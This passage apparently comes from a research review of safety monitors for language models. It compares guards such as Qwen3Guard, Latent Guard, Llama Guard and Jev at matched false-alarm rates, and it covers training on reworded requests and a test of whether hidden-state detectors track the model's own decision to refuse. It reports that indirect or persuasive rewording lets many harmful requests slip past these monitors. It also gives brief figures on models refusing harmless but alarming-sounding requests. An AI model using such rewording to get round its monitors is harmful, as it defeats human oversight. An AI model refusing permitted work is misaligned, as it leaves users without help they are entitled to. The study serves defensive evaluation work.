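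Combining monitors helped little. When an alarm from either WildGuard or gpt-oss-safeguard counted, the pair missed 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But the pair flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts, and at that false alarm rate gpt-oss-safeguard alone would have missed 116. When Karne raised both thresholds to bring the pair's false alarms back to 1%, the pair missed 163.

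The two monitors' overlapping misses explain only part of this. If their misses had been independent, the pair would still have missed about 149, hardly fewer than the best single monitor. Most of the benefit disappears because each monitor has to flag less readily to leave room for the other's false alarms. Averaging their scores worked better, with 133 misses, but it beat the best single monitor for only one of the 21 pairs.

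### Training on every wording

Karne's remedy is to train a guard on all three wordings, so that explicitness no longer predicts the label. The training used 450 of the harmful requests, and the test used the other 197. After each round, Karne reset the threshold to allow false alarms on 1% of ordinary prompts. These are the results for Qwen3Guard:

| Training data | Recall on answered indirect requests | False alarms on indirect harmless requests | False alarms on XSTest | Recall on 24 other harmful test sets |
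|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| As above, with two additions | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

When only harmful requests came in three wordings, the guard learned to treat indirect phrasing as a sign of harm. Writing the harmless requests in three wordings too largely corrected this. To handle harmless questions that contain words such as "kill", the version in the last row adds both more harmless requests with such words and a penalty for moving the guard's scores on harmless text away from their original values.

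When Karne added 1,350 harmless questions from OR-Bench, a more obvious source of harmless examples, recall on requests framed as persuasion fell from 36% to 4%. The OR-Bench questions are often indirect and close to a dangerous topic, so the guard seems to have learned that this style is safe.

The improvement on new indirect requests is large, but the same rewriting model and instructions produced the training and test wordings, so some of it may come from recognising their style. The results on other test sets are less impressive. If the original guard is allowed to flag 2% of ordinary prompts instead of 1%, it catches 53% of the harmful requests in those sets and flags 1.6% of XSTest. Its recall is then about the same as that of the version in the last row, and it raises fewer false alarms on XSTest. At that setting, the original guard still catches only 45% of the answered indirect requests,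 so the training helps most with the weakness it was designed to correct.

### The same number of false alarms as the model

A monitor can always catch more harm by flagging more requests overall. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, therefore compare monitors with refusals at the same false alarm rate. (This is a different Mishra from the leader of the partial-answer study.) The researchers gave 15 open models 2,248 reworded requests, 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless. The median model refused 4.5% of the harmless requests, or about 24. For each model, they set every monitor to flag as many harmless requests as that model had refused.

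They read the hidden states at two points. At the last token of the user's request, the model has processed the whole request. At the last token before its reply, after some fixed formatting text, it is about to choose its first word. The results are medians across the models:

| Detector | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| Model's own refusal | 32% |
| Latent Guard, end of request | 23% |
| Linear probe, end of request | 32% |
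| Text classifier trained on the same examples as the probe | 33% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Jev, a commercial decision model | 67% |

The hidden states at the end of the request were no more useful than a simple text classifier that used a separate small model's numerical summary of each request. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) similarly found that a method based on hidden states averaged the same score on new kinds of compliance and safety data as a classifier that only counts words and short phrases.

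Just before the reply, Latent Guard beat the refusals of 12 models and lost to none. Its median gain was 7.4 percentage points, less than the difference between the medians in the table. To find out whether it was judging the request or detecting the model's plan to refuse, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar looked at prompts that model $A$ refused and model $B$ answered, or the reverse. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the chance that $A$'s score is higher on a prompt $A$ refused than on one it answered. The test statistic is

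$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

If the score depends only on the prompt, it ranks the prompts in the same order for both models. Any gain in predicting $A$'s refusals then comes with an equal loss in predicting $B$'s, so the result is zero. Latent Guard's median was 0.05 at the end of the request and 0.42 just before the reply. The model's probability of opening with a refusal scored 0.49. Of the 38 detectors based on hidden states, only those with a result of at least 0.25 clearly beat the refusals. These detectors seem to gain by measuring how close the model came to refusing.

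One can split that gain into two parts. If the model refuses a share $\hat\pi$ of harmful requests, and the monitor catches $h_{\text{ref}}$ of those and $h_{\text{ans}}$ of the ones it answers, the gain is

$$\Delta = (1-\hat\pi)\,h_{\text{ans}} - \hat\pi\,(1-h_{\text{ref}})$$

For Latent Guard just before the reply, the median values are 0.32 for $\hat\pi$, 0.94 for $h_{\text{ref}}$ and 0.18 for $h_{\text{ans}}$. The monitor loses about 2 points on refused requests and gains 12 on answered ones.

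The 12 points are less valuable than they look, because the team counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as an answer. A language model reviewed 135 such replies from three models to harmful requests and classified only 13 as giving harmful help. Many others were partial or sanitised, or refused in different words. If those replies are typical, only about 6% of the harmful requests led to harmful help. The catch rates in the table therefore mostly measure how well a detector recognises harmful requests rather than how many harmful answers it would prevent.

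### Harmless requests that sound alarming

The 536 harmless requests include 236 ordinary instructions in which a language model had changed a word or two to sound violent or criminal. One asks for synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay's opening paragraph. Llama 3 8B answered it, but Latent Guard flagged it at the end of the request, apparently because of the word "murder". A monitor that copies the model's decision also flags harmless requests that the model refuses, as when Gemma 3 12B refused this one and Latent Guard flagged it just before the reply.

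Detectors that don't follow the model's decision also had their only clear advantage on the alarming requests. When the team matched false alarms on these 236 requests alone, probes trained on 2,000 examples of each class caught 47 to 57 percentage points more harmful requests than the models refused. A text classifier trained on the same examples caught about 3 points more. The linear probe at the end of the request had become less likely to flag harmless requests for alarming words, but with this matching it still flagged 59% of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, compared with the models' 4%.

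These results help explain why monitors can look much better in other tests. When its threshold was based on plainly worded harmless requests, the same probe flagged 79% of the harmful jailbreak requests that the models answered, but also 35% of the reworded harmless requests. A developer who tested only plainly worded harmless requests would see the high recall but not most of the false positives.

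### What applies to unfinished answers

Karne's monitors and those that Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar tested all give their verdicts before the answer begins. Their results apply directly to query checks, such as SAGE, MetaDefense's first check and A2D's early rejection, but they don't measure recall for SafeProbing, the red flag token or a streaming guard, which can also use the answer. Only the study of 41,944 pairs tests partial answers, and it uses separate classifiers, so none of the three tests measures self-monitoring during generation.

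Defenders of self-monitoring could argue that a monitor that missed an indirect request would get another chance if the model began to answer it. In Karne's study, 86% of the 344 requests drew at least one harmful answer, and Llama Guard's improvement when it could read the answer shows how much an answer can add. But nobody has run a monitor on Karne's answers, and harm may be hard to detect there too if the model replies to indirect requests in equally indirect language. Running the monitor on these answers with and without the original request would show how much the request's soft wording affects its judgments.

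The defender could also apply Karne's standard to earlier results. SafeProbing's average defence success on Qwen2.5 7B implies that it stopped about 93% of the answers that would otherwise have been harmful, which is recall on the cases that matter. The comparison with Karne's monitors is still loose, because SafeProbing was tested against jailbreaks, which often lead to openly harmful instructions, and its threshold wasn't set to Karne's 1% false alarm rate.

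The evidence that hidden states reveal the model's decision is a weaker objection to these monitors once the model has started answering. A monitor that only tracked the decision to comply would not flag harmful instructions as the model wrote them. SafeProbing's disclaimer became very likely while the model was writing such instructions, even though the model kept going, so at least in these answers, the judgement of harm was distinct from the decision to continue. The disagreement test could check this more widely by giving two models the same partial answer and comparing their scores with whether each one continues or backs out.

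A separate monitor can miss the same harmful requests that the model misses. At the same false alarm rate, Llama Guard caught 19% of the harmful requests that models answered, about the same as Latent Guard's 18%. Jev caught 52%, but its developer hasn't published its size or training data, and each check requires a call to an outside service. Jev also missed 46% of the requests it had caught in plain form when they were reworded persuasively.

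Of the 750 harmful requests framed as persuasion, Llama 3 8B answered 366 that Llama Guard 3 and both versions of Latent Guard all failed to flag. Gemma 3 12B answered 411 such requests, and Qwen3 8B answered 568. Many of those answers were probably harmless, judging by the review of 135 replies. To stop the harmful ones, a system that relied on these monitors would also have to check the model's answers.
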